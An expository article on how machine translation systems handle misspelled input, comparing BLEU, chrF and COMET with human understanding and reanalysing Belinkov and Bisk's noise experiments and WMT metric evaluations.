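# Measuring how well translation systems cope with misspelled text: BLEU, human understanding and the character changes that matter

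## Noisy text, translation systems and three meanings of "understood"

Much of the text that machine translation systems receive is typed and contains misspellings, so researchers test how well the systems handle them. They usually take sentences that already have a good human translation, alter some of the letters, translate the altered sentences and record how far an automatic score falls. That score is most often BLEU, which depends on how many short runs of words the machine's translation shares with the human one. In an early test of this kind, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) found steep falls and concluded that the systems fail on texts that people have no trouble comprehending. This conclusion compares a score for translations with a claim about human readers, so judging it requires knowing which readers are meant and which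 text they are supposed to understand.

### From typist to reader

Suppose a French speaker means to ask *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?") but types *Puorquoi faire cela ?*, an example from *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019). A translation system translates the misspelled line into English, and an English speaker who knows no French sees only the translation. If the misspelling caused a translation error, the reader cannot trace it to two swapped letters.

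The source is the text that goes into the system, and the output is the system's translation. The reference is a human translation to compare the output with, here "Why do this?". A perturbation, also called noise, is a change to the source, such as the swap of *o* and *u* above.

A robustness test adds misspellings to the source text but keeps the same English reference translation, because a typo does not change what the writer meant. If the score is lower for the misspelled source than for the clean one, the output matches that reference less closely.

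This reasoning holds only while the perturbed source keeps its meaning. Michel and colleagues give the counterexample of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A system that translates the new sentence correctly will still score worse against the old reference. A misspelling can have the same effect by accident. For example, dropping the "i" from "noise" gives "nose", a different word with its own translation. The rest of the sentence often reveals the mistake, but not always.

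Text with naturally occurring misspellings raises a further difficulty, because someone has to decide what its reference translation should look like. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the translation guidelines behind four collections of social media and forum posts. All four call for correct spelling and grammar in the reference, but they differ on stretched words and capitals used for emphasis. One collection standardises these, while the other three preserve them, so that French *ouiii* becomes "yesss". When Nishimwe and colleagues added such guidelines to language models' prompts, the scores changed, and they improved when the guidelines matched those of the collection. A low score on text with slang or emphasis may therefore reflect only a difference in guidelines.

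### Three things a reader can fail to understand

*Source readability* is how well a person can recover the intended text from the perturbed source. Only someone who knows the source language can judge it. *Output intelligibility* is how well a reader can understand the translation, whether or not it is correct. Judging it requires knowing only the output language. *Adequacy*, also called fidelity, is how much of the intended source's meaning the translation conveys. Judging it means comparing two texts, so the judge must be bilingual or have a trustworthy reference translation.

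*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's older pair of terms, fluency and adequacy, to an evaluation from 1993. Fluency there means that the output is well formed in its language, which overlaps with intelligibility but is not the same. One of the flawed translations in the paper's materials, "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", is strange English for a Spanish sentence about a string instrument, yet most people would know roughly where to look. Usage varies, and *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) defines fluency as grammar and understandability together.

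A machine may recover the meaning of a source text that people can't read. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters of every word in 418 sentences from news quizzes, leaving only numerals intact, so that "Augusta National", for example, became "atgsuAu ntaaNloi". They then asked language models to restore the originals. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reduced the edit distance (the number of single-character changes separating two texts) between the scrambled sentences and the originals by more than 95 percent. Cao and colleagues did not test translation or human readers, though they describe the task as often hard for people. Still, a system that can restore a sentence has what it needs to translate it, so a good translation doesn't prove that a person could have read the source.

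Output intelligibility seldom fails alone, because garbled sentences tend to lose content as well. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) found a fairly pure case by accident in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, which tested Google Translate on 20 common English discharge instructions. Their first Farsi worksheet showed the right-to-left script running from left to right, and the volunteer could not read it. However, the two Farsi speakers who rated the translations judged the meaning intact in 27 of 40 cases, so the unreadable version must have contained much of the content.

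In one example from the same study, the English was clear and the Chinese was not hard to follow, but the translation lacked adequacy. The English began "Your Coumadin level was too high today", followed by an instruction to take no more of the drug, a blood thinner, until a doctor had reviewed the results. In the Chinese, "Coumadin" became "soybean", so a patient who followed the instruction would have given up soybeans and gone on taking the drug.

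In a more public case in July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted condolences in Kannada for an actress. The automatic English translation on Instagram implied that Siddaramaiah himself had died, as Orie reported for CNN in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*. The full translation, quoted in VnExpress' *Meta apologizes for AI translation error*, opens with a clear but false statement, "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away", and then breaks down into fragments.

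Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, call translations that are fluent but not adequate "misleading". They counted 434 among 43,911 segments from systems in a 2016 translation competition, just under one percent. The people who most need a translation are poorly equipped to notice when it misleads them. Xiao and colleagues studied this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, who read short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched. One message, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas*, says that the writer stepped on letters and signs in many languages, and the right picture showed a floor with characters on it. The English read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested the other picture, a wall of handwritten sticky notes. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often when a translation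 was misleading in this way. Those with no Spanish did not reliably spot even the clumsy English that native speakers had noticed in earlier checks. Visitors with high proficiency did not make more wrong choices when the translation was misleading, but there were only 36 of them, so this result is less certain.

Xiao and colleagues produced some of these flawed translations by deliberately misspelling the Spanish before translating it, but such errors also occur unintentionally. In a 2019 study, researchers ran 100 sets of emergency discharge instructions through Google Translate. Kurtzman, writing for the University of California, San Francisco, reported that most of the potentially harmful mistranslations resulted from typing or grammar errors in the English. Someone who read English would have understood the originals correctly. A related abstract, *Use of the Updated Google Translate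 Algorithm*, reports that for Chinese, the odds of potentially significant harm were about three times as high for sentences with spelling or grammar anomalies (odds ratio 3.1, 95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 7.2). That interval is wide, the figure combines spelling with grammar, and the estimate for colloquial English was higher, at 5.9.

Newer tools appear to do better with such material. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, compared with 81 percent for Chinese in the 2019 study. Results for Russian were weaker. Wu and colleagues tested tools as they were in September 2024, using English texts that physicians had written with care. Professional translators still flagged potentially harmful errors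 from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot, but none from ChatGPT-4.

Translation systems can also fail in different ways on the same readable source. Belinkov and Bisk took a German passage with the inner letters of its words shuffled, beginning *Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstit*, and gave it to a native speaker who had not seen it before. The speaker easily translated it as saying that, according to a Cambridge study, the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. One system's output called "Cambridge Universtte" one of the most important features of "the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated the claim. This is nearly grammatical but has almost nothing to do with the source. Another system copied most of the scrambled German straight into its English. A third produced English words in plausible order about "a little bit of crude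 oil in a little bit of recycling". An English reader would see at once that the second system had failed, but might puzzle over the first output for some time.

### Kinds of misspelling

Most experiments use a handful of character edits. Applied to the word "problem", they look like this:

| Edit | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | Two letters, usually neighbours, change places | probelm |
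| Substitution | Another letter replaces one of the originals | problrm |
| Deletion | One letter drops out | probem |
| Insertion | An extra letter slips in | probklem |
| Middle scramble | The letters between the first and the last take a random order | pbleorm |
| Full scramble | All the letters take a random order | lmeobrp |

Transpositions and scrambles keep every letter of a word and change only the order, while a substitution replaces a letter with a wrong one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that the single-letter edits correspond to ordinary typing accidents, in which a finger hits a neighbouring key, presses two keys at once or misses a key, or the two hands get out of step and letters change places. Nobody types a full scramble by mistake, and it serves as an extreme case.

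Synthetic noise is generated by a rule, while natural noise comes from errors people made. The two can look very different. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors from their German data and found that 34 percent spelled the word as it sounds, as in *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32 percent were omissions, as in *Babysiter* for *Babysitter*. None of their synthetic edits directly imitated either type. Swapped keys made up only part of the remaining third.

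The "natural" noise in Belinkov and Bisk's tests was only partly natural. They had no naturally misspelled text with translations, so they collected people's errors from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing and listed them by word. They then replaced every word in their test texts for which the list had an error. This changed 40 percent of the words in German, 41 percent in French and 51 percent in Czech, more than most writers would misspell.

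To make synthetic typos more realistic, Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that follows each language's keyboard layout, is more likely to alter longer words and transposes only letters typed with different hands. Judges who saw 15 English sentences with its typos found 10 of them natural on average, against fewer than 5 when the same kinds of edit ignored the keyboard. The program had no advantage in Arabic. When a small open model from Google translated the noisy text, its scores were almost the same for all types of noise at a typo rate of 10 percent. At 70 percent, it scored 29.7 with keyboard-based typos, 24.2 with the cruder edits and 22.5 with errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The Wikipedia errors also include some words replaced by others with different meanings, so their lower score is not due to spelling alone.

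### Why one letter can matter so much to a system

Most current systems process text in subword pieces rather than letter by letter. A component called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, which usually includes common words whole but rarer words only in parts. The system then uses a separate set of numbers for each piece. A misspelled word is usually not on the list, so the tokenizer builds it from other pieces, and one misplaced letter can leave it with no pieces in common with the correct spelling.

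The Llama 3.2 tokenizer keeps "doctor" as a single piece but splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show in *TokSuite*. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one piece, while "develpoment" is four: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". A misspelling can also cause errors when the word stays in one piece. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them to complete simple statements. Changing "week" to "weak" in a sentence about the number of days in a week led 6 of the 14 to a wrong answer, although both words exist as single pieces. GPT-4, however, restored scrambled sentences whose pieces bore hardly any relation to the original ones, so a system can learn to overcome the damage.

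The misspellings that people find hard to read are not necessarily the ones a tokenizer handles badly, which leaves two questions open. The first is whether a score based on the overlap of n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or characters) tracks understanding when the input is noisy and, if so, whether it tracks the readability of the source, the intelligibility of the output or the adequacy of the translation. The second is which edits reduce understanding most, both for people who read the misspelled source and for people who have only the translation.

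## What BLEU counts, and what it misses

Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2002. Human evaluations of translation systems could take months, while developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know quickly whether a change had helped. The IBM team meant BLEU to compare systems over a whole test set, and its scores are much more erratic on single sentences.

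### The formula

For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the share of *n*-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference. These shares are the precisions p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. A repeated run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, the output "help help help help" would have a perfect p₁ against any reference containing "help". Clipping reduces p₁ to 1/4 if the reference contains "help" once.

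Precision does not penalise omissions, so a system could score well with very short outputs. To prevent this, the formula includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the output in words, *c*, and the length of the reference, *r*:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, so it is zero whenever one of the four precisions is zero. This matters a great deal when scoring a single sentence but seldom over a test set, because BLEU adds up the matches, totals and lengths for all the sentences before dividing.

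### One sentence and several translations

A translation can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still get a very high BLEU score. If the reference is "The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help" and a system leaves out only "not", all 11 words of its output occur in the reference. So do 9 of the 10 word pairs, 7 of the 9 three-word runs and 5 of the 8 four-word runs, because only those that contain "could solve" fail to match. The geometric mean of these four proportions is 0.813, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 12/11), or 0.913, and the score is 74.3.

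Now suppose the output is "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". Most English readers will understand it, but the precisions are 8/12, 3/11, 0/10 and 0/9, so BLEU is 0. Programs usually replace such zeros with small numbers, which is called smoothing. With the default smoothing in SacreBLEU, a widely used program, the sentence scores 12.6. If the two outputs make up the whole test set, the pooled precisions are 19/23, 12/21, 7/19 and 5/17, and BLEU is 45.5 without any smoothing.

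A correct paraphrase scores no higher than the misspelled sentence. "The lad was unable to crack the problem and therefore sought assistance" shares three words and one word pair with the reference, so it also scores 0, or 7.5 with smoothing. BLEU allows several references per sentence, which gives a paraphrase more chances to match, but most test sets have only one.

BLEU also does not account for meaning when a single word changes. If "problem" becomes "puzzle", the output loses one matching word, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four, and the score drops to 73.5. Changing "problem" to "probelm" or "penguin" gives the same score. All three versions score slightly lower than the one without "not".

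BLEU also ignores where the matching runs appear in the sentence. If we split the output that lacks "not" after "could" and swap the two parts, we get "solve the problem so he asked for help The boy could". The same runs match as before, so the score is still 74.3. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) used reordering as part of their case against the field's reliance on BLEU in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two examples in which BLEU scores conflicted with human judgments.

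The misspelled output is the least realistic of these examples. Translation systems are trained on mostly correct text and seldom produce "slove" or "aksed". The main exception is when a system copies a word it does not recognise from the source, as one of Belinkov and Bisk's systems did when it carried scrambled German over into English. In a noise test the typos are in the source, and they more often lead to a wrong word, a missing word or a sentence about something else. BLEU's penalty for misspelled output therefore explains little of the fall in score. Its equal treatment of "puzzle" and "penguin" matters more, because a typo in the source can cause either kind of change.

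### Counting characters instead of words

Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It compares runs of one to six characters, usually after removing the spaces. P is the average of the six precisions. R is the average of the six recalls, where recall is the share of the reference's runs that the output contains. The usual version gives recall twice the importance of precision:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

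In the sentence with four typos, all 45 letters match those of the reference, as do 33 of the 44 pairs, 27 of the 43 runs of three, 22 of the 42 runs of four, 17 of the 41 runs of five and 12 of the 40 runs of six. The output is as long as the reference, so P and R are equal, and the score is 60.3. The table gives both scores, without smoothing, for all the outputs.

| Output | For the reader | BLEU | chrF |
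|---|---|---|---|
| The boy could solve the problem so he asked for help | Clear but false | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| solve the problem so he asked for help The boy could | Jumbled | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| The boy could not solve the probelm so he asked for help | Clear and correct | 73.5 | 90.0 |
| The boy could not solve the puzzle so he asked for help | Clear and correct | 73.5 | 81.3 |
| The boy could not solve the penguin so he asked for help | Absurd | 73.5 | 80.2 |
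| The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help | Readable and correct | 0 | 60.3 |
| The lad was unable to crack the problem and therefore sought assistance | Clear and correct | 0 | 30.7 |

chrF is much kinder to typos, and Michel and colleagues found that it tracked human judgments of perturbed sentences better than BLEU did. It hardly separates a synonym from nonsense, however, and the false translation still scores far above the paraphrase. Neither formula includes the source, so neither can measure source readability. Neither checks intelligibility either, as the jumbled sentence shows. At best they approximate adequacy, on the assumption that a translation with the right meaning will share its wording with the reference.

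### COMET and the choice of source

COMET replaces counting with a prediction of how people would rate the translation. The version in most common use, COMET-22, passes the source, the output and the reference through XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages. This yields a vector, a long list of numbers, for each text. If *s*, *h* and *r* are the vectors for the source, the output and the reference, COMET joins six lists into one:

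[h ; r ; h⊙s ; h⊙r ; |h − s| ; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. A small neural network then turns the combined list into a score. Its developers trained it on direct assessments, in which people rate translations on a scale, from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluations of 2017 to 2019. They also used another set of rated translations, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Because the score comes from comparing learned vectors, "puzzle" can score higher than "penguin".

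COMET, unlike BLEU, uses the source sentence, so in a noise test the experimenter must choose between giving it the clean version and the misspelled one. The source's vector enters two of the six lists, so using the misspelled version changes those lists and can lower the score even when the translation stays the same. With the clean version, any change in the score comes from the output, and the score estimates adequacy. The choice matters even more for COMETKiwi, a related metric that uses no reference and scores the output against the source alone.

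### What agreement with human ratings proves

Researchers usually test an automatic score by correlating it with human ratings. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 such correlations from 34 papers. They support using BLEU for what Reiter calls diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for evaluating individual texts, for evaluating language technology other than translation, or for testing scientific hypotheses. Translating a test set with and without typos to find a system's weaknesses is close to the diagnostic use. The claim that machines fail where people would understand is a scientific hypothesis, so by Reiter's standard a fall in BLEU cannot establish it.

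Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few systems of unusual quality can produce a misleadingly high correlation between BLEU and human ratings. Suppose that four good systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33 and human ratings of 72, 70, 71 and 69. The correlation is −0.8, so BLEU ranks them almost backwards. Adding one very bad system, with a BLEU score of 10 and a rating of 30, raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU still ranks the four good systems just as badly.

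Noise tests are prone to the same effect. When every word in the input is scrambled, a system behaves like the very bad fifth system, so its BLEU score and human ratings will both fall. That agreement doesn't show that BLEU can be used to determine which of two light kinds of noise does more harm.

### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

WMT tests automatic scores against new human ratings every year. By 2022 its organisers thought the case against BLEU was so clear that they put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report. The result was different three years later, when Lavie and colleagues tested 48 scoring methods on translations in 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for most pairs. For most pairs, human raters scored the translations from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

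The evaluation measured agreement between automatic scores and human ratings in two ways. For whole systems, it checked whether the score and the ratings gave similar statistical confidence that one system in each pair was better. For segments, which in 2025 were often whole paragraphs, it checked whether the score ranked two translations of the same source as the human rater had, allowing for ties. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

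The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces figures for eight language pairs from the report on the 2026 evaluation. These figures include spBLEU, which applies the BLEU formula to subword pieces instead of words, but not plain BLEU.

| Score | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
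| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The figures for different years are not comparable, because the languages changed and the 2026 segment figures come from a correlation that takes account of how far apart two ratings are. Within each year, chrF did at least as well as spBLEU on both measures, and COMET-22 did worse than both at comparing systems. General language models, given only written instructions on how to rate, were best at comparing systems in both years. On segments, GPT-4.1 did worse than the simple formulas in 2025, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did much better than they did in 2026. But a language-model judge that used Llama 3.3 averaged 0.697 over the two 2026 measures, below chrF's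 0.746.

Alon Lavie and colleagues call it surprising that the simple formulas did so well, and do not fully explain it. The 2025 texts were longer and deliberately harder than before, and the languages were more varied. Lavie, one of the organisers, told a podcast by Slator, a language-industry news outlet, that scores built on older training data, COMET in particular, were biased by that data.

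COMET's popularity is part of its problem, because some developers tune their translation systems to raise COMET or similar scores, and those systems then score too high. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that had probably not been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. This suggests the two were about equally good at comparing the remaining systems.

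The segment results are less reliable than their three decimal places imply. The 2025 test included a score that was deliberately given the output without the source or the reference, so it could not check adequacy. It reached 0.494 on segments, not far below BLEU's 0.543. Human ratings of single passages also vary widely. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to rate 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their ratings of the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When in effect choosing the better of two translations, the average annotator agreed with an expert-revised consensus only 54.7 percent of the time.

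The references changed in 2026 too. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, but WMT (2026) announced that the new ones would be edited machine translations or synthetically generated. An edited machine translation keeps much of the machine's wording, which could favour systems that produce similar wording. This affects BLEU and chrF most directly because they measure only shared wording.

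### Small errors that change the meaning

Correlations over thousands of ordinary translations are a poor test of whether a score catches rare but serious mistakes, such as a missing "not". Researchers test this by building pairs of translations, one good and one with a known error, and checking whether the good one gets the better score.

In 2022, Karpinska and colleagues tested translation scores on DEMETR, a collection of English translations with 35 kinds of planted change. Learned scores ranked the good translation higher much more reliably than word-matching scores did, but their sensitivity was uneven. COMET was far more sensitive to a repeated word, which a reader can skip, than to a change of verbal aspect, such as "was leaving" for "left". Amrhein and Sennrich, also in 2022, found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names.

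ACES, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou published in the same year, covers 68 kinds of accuracy error, from altered characters and words to mistakes that take real-world knowledge to spot. They advised developers to make scores depend more on the source and less on surface overlap with the reference. That advice makes sense for clean text, but in a noise test, the more a score depends on the source, the more important it is to supply the clean version.

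COMET has difficulty with misspelled output for a different reason. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, which also works on subword pieces, so "probelm" will get credit only if the model has learned to connect it with "problem".

Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 WMT evaluation, to which research teams contributed new test pairs, automatic scores were still susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content and unstable on very low-quality translations. Heavy noise tends to produce both kinds of output. Some systems also wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, for example Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues used F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, to measure how well each scorer identified translations that a human rater had placed below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86 percent, the language model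 Claude 4 reached 73, COMET-22 42, BLEU 18 and chrF 17.

Scores from learned metrics may also not be comparable across languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that translations of equal quality received different scores in different languages. If typos lower a system's COMET score by 0.05 in French and 0.08 in Czech, they have not necessarily harmed the Czech translations more.

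### What a difference in BLEU is worth

BLEU has remained in use partly because anyone can check it. Readers can work through the example above by hand and trace a suspicious result to particular words. BLEU takes very little computing power and needs no training data. It will also give the same result in ten years, provided that researchers record how they divided the text into words and which smoothing they used. SacreBLEU prints these settings so that researchers can report them. BLEU suits a noise test better than a contest between systems, because a noise test compares one system with itself on the same sentences and references. If the system habitually writes "puzzle" where the reference has "problem", that lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

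This defence depends on good references. Human raters placed the reference translation above every system in some of the 2025 language pairs, but only in the middle in others. In the second group, system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.151 lower for BLEU and 0.152 lower for chrF, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22.

Large differences in BLEU usually match differences in human ratings. Lavie and colleagues pooled the 14 language pairs with references and measured how far apart two systems' scores had to be for 80 percent confidence that human ratings differed significantly in the same direction. The gap was 3.0 points in BLEU, 2.8 in chrF or 0.017 in COMET-22. A gap of only 0.87 BLEU points gave 80 percent confidence that the difference in BLEU itself was statistically significant. A fall of one or two BLEU points under noise may therefore be statistically significant but too small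 for people to notice in the translations.

The three-point threshold comes from comparing different systems on the same unperturbed texts, not from the BLEU formula. It works because worse systems usually make more real mistakes. If a system translates a test set of 12-word sentences exactly as in the references, replacing one word near the middle of every eighth output lowers BLEU by about three points, whether the new words are synonyms or nonsense. To interpret a fall in BLEU in a noise test, one has to know which kind of change the typos caused.

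## The fall in BLEU under noise, and what was inferred from it

Belinkov and Bisk reported falls far larger than three BLEU points. They introduced character errors into TED talks in French, German and Czech, translated the result into English, and found that every kind of synthetic noise cut BLEU by more than 70 percent. Peters and Martins (2024) write in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that for years afterwards the conventional wisdom was that neural translation systems are highly sensitive to noise. We can infer less about human readers from these scores than the original conclusion suggests, though the scores themselves are not in doubt.

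### Three systems and five kinds of noise

The three systems process letters differently. One, char2char, works on single characters, while Nematus works on subword pieces. The third, charCNN, treats each word as a unit but calculates its vector from overlapping stretches of six letters. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on TED talks themselves. They used ready-made versions of the other two, for German and Czech only. The test sets had about 800 French, 1,400 German and 1,000 Czech sentences, and each had five noisy versions:

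- *Swap* exchanges one pair of neighbouring letters in every word of four or more letters, but never moves the first or last letter.
- *Middle scramble* reorders the inner letters, again only in words of four or more letters.
- *Full scramble* shuffles all the letters of every word.
- *Keyboard typo* replaces one letter in each word with a neighbour on the usual keyboard for that language.
- *Natural noise* inserts the listed human errors, which changed 40 to 51 percent of all words, but only 25 percent of German and 32 percent of Czech words with more than four letters.

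| Source language and system | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
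| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

The columns differ in how many words they damage, so they don't reliably rank letter changes by harm. Belinkov and Bisk expected keyboard typos to be much easier than scrambles, because most of the word stays intact, but in six of the seven rows BLEU was lower with keyboard typos than with the middle scramble. A wrong letter may be worse for these systems than a displaced one, but the keyboard typos also changed words of two and three letters, which the middle scramble left alone. Of the noise types, natural noise gave the highest BLEU in every row, but it also left about half of the words unchanged.

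Nematus did worse with one swap per word than with a middle scramble, although a scramble usually moves more letters. Chance may be part of the explanation, because a random order leaves the two inner letters of a four-letter word in place half the time.

Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether a spell checker could repair the damage. They ran the texts with natural errors through Google Translate, both unchanged and after accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker for every mistake it flagged. In French, BLEU fell from 43.3 on clean text to 16.7 with errors, and correction raised it to 21.4. In German, it fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0. In Czech, it fell from 26.5 to 12.3, and correction lowered it slightly further, to 11.2, because the checker often offered a long list of inflected forms and the first was wrong.

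Later correctors did better on artificial typos. Peters and Martins put a neural corrector in front of a small English-French system and gained more than 40 points on COMET's 100-point scale when at least half of the words had typos. On Reddit posts, the same corrector lowered the score by at least one point for every system they tried.

### What one damaged word costs

BLEU falls faster than the share of wrong words rises. Suppose that a share *f* of the words in the output become wrong at random and the rest stay as they were. A matching run of *n* words survives only if none of its words is among the wrong ones, which has a probability of (1 − f)^n. Each of the four precisions shrinks by its own factor of this kind. BLEU takes their geometric mean, so the exponents 1, 2, 3 and 4 average out to 2.5:

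noisy BLEU ≈ clean BLEU × (1 − f)^2.5

With one word in ten wrong, BLEU loses 23 percent. With four in ten wrong, it loses 72 percent.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, report measurements that can be compared with this formula. They inserted the same kind of listed errors into TED talks, but at several rates, and counted how many words changed at each rate. The last column below applies the formula to their scores on clean text, assuming that each damaged source word spoils exactly one English word.

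| Source language | Words damaged | BLEU measured | BLEU from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | – |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | – |
| French | 3.3% | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 27.6 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | – |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 23.5 |
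| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 13.6 |

All nine noisy scores are higher than the formula predicts, so BLEU fell no more than it would if every misspelling spoiled only one word of the translation. The system probably recovered some misspelled words and lost whole phrases around others, but BLEU does not show how often each happened. The score for Belinkov and Bisk's natural noise is also higher than predicted. With 41 percent of the French words damaged, the formula gives 11.4, and charCNN scored 17.4.

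A fall in BLEU from 34 to 12 does not by itself show that a system has stopped producing coherent sentences, because errors in individual words would produce the same drop. A translation with two wrong words in five may still be useless, however.

Real text also contains far fewer misspelled words than these tests. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.18 percent of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. In Karpukhin and colleagues' German test, damaging 2.4 percent of the words lowered BLEU by 1.5 points, about half the gap at which human raters can usually be expected to prefer one system to another. A small average drop like this can still hide a few sentences in which one typo completely changed the meaning.

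### From scores to readers

Belinkov and Bisk state that people easily read text with this kind of noise and that the systems' BLEU scores on it collapse. They conclude that the systems fail where people do not. This conclusion also depends on the assumptions that a collapse in BLEU means the translations are bad and that people would have coped with the same texts.

Very little evidence supports the second assumption. Belinkov and Bisk cite psychological studies, including one in which jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11 percent, but they note that most of this literature concerns English. Their own human evidence was one German speaker's translation of one scrambled sentence. Nobody read the TED test sets in any of the five noisy versions, or any noisy French or Czech.

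The German sentence was also easier than most of the test material. Many of its words are one swap away from the correct spelling, such as *Stduie* for *Studie* ("study") and *kenie* for *keine* ("no"), and its short words are mostly intact. Being able to read it is little evidence that someone could understand text in which every word has a wrong letter, and even less that they could understand a full scramble. Belinkov and Bisk write that people can decipher random letter orders without training, but they did not test this.

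A fair comparison would give the noisy sentences to human translators and score their translations the same way as the systems' output. It would also need human translations of the clean sentences, because a good human translation can score far below 100 BLEU against someone else's reference. In *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, Anastasopoulos (2019) recommended such a study for ungrammatical text, with several translators working on both original and corrected sentences, but could not afford to run it. Anastasopoulos wrote that it was unknown how well people can translate such text.

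The assumption about bad translations is much safer, at least for heavy noise. All three systems produced nonsense or untranslated German for the scrambled sentence. When Belinkov and Bisk tried a version of it on Google Translate in February 2018, the output included "advancing the boulders in a Wrot". Readers can see that this is a failure without a rating scale, and BLEU is most dependable when separating very bad output from good. Belinkov and Bisk therefore had good reason to say that the systems of 2017 could not translate heavily damaged text.

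That defence is weaker for newer systems, whose errors are less obvious. Peters and Martins measured how predictable the English output was to a language model, as a rough indication of fluency. When they swapped letters in French sentences, two of the newer systems kept producing fluent English as the noise increased, although their COMET scores fell. A reader might find such output easy to understand without realising that part of the meaning is missing.

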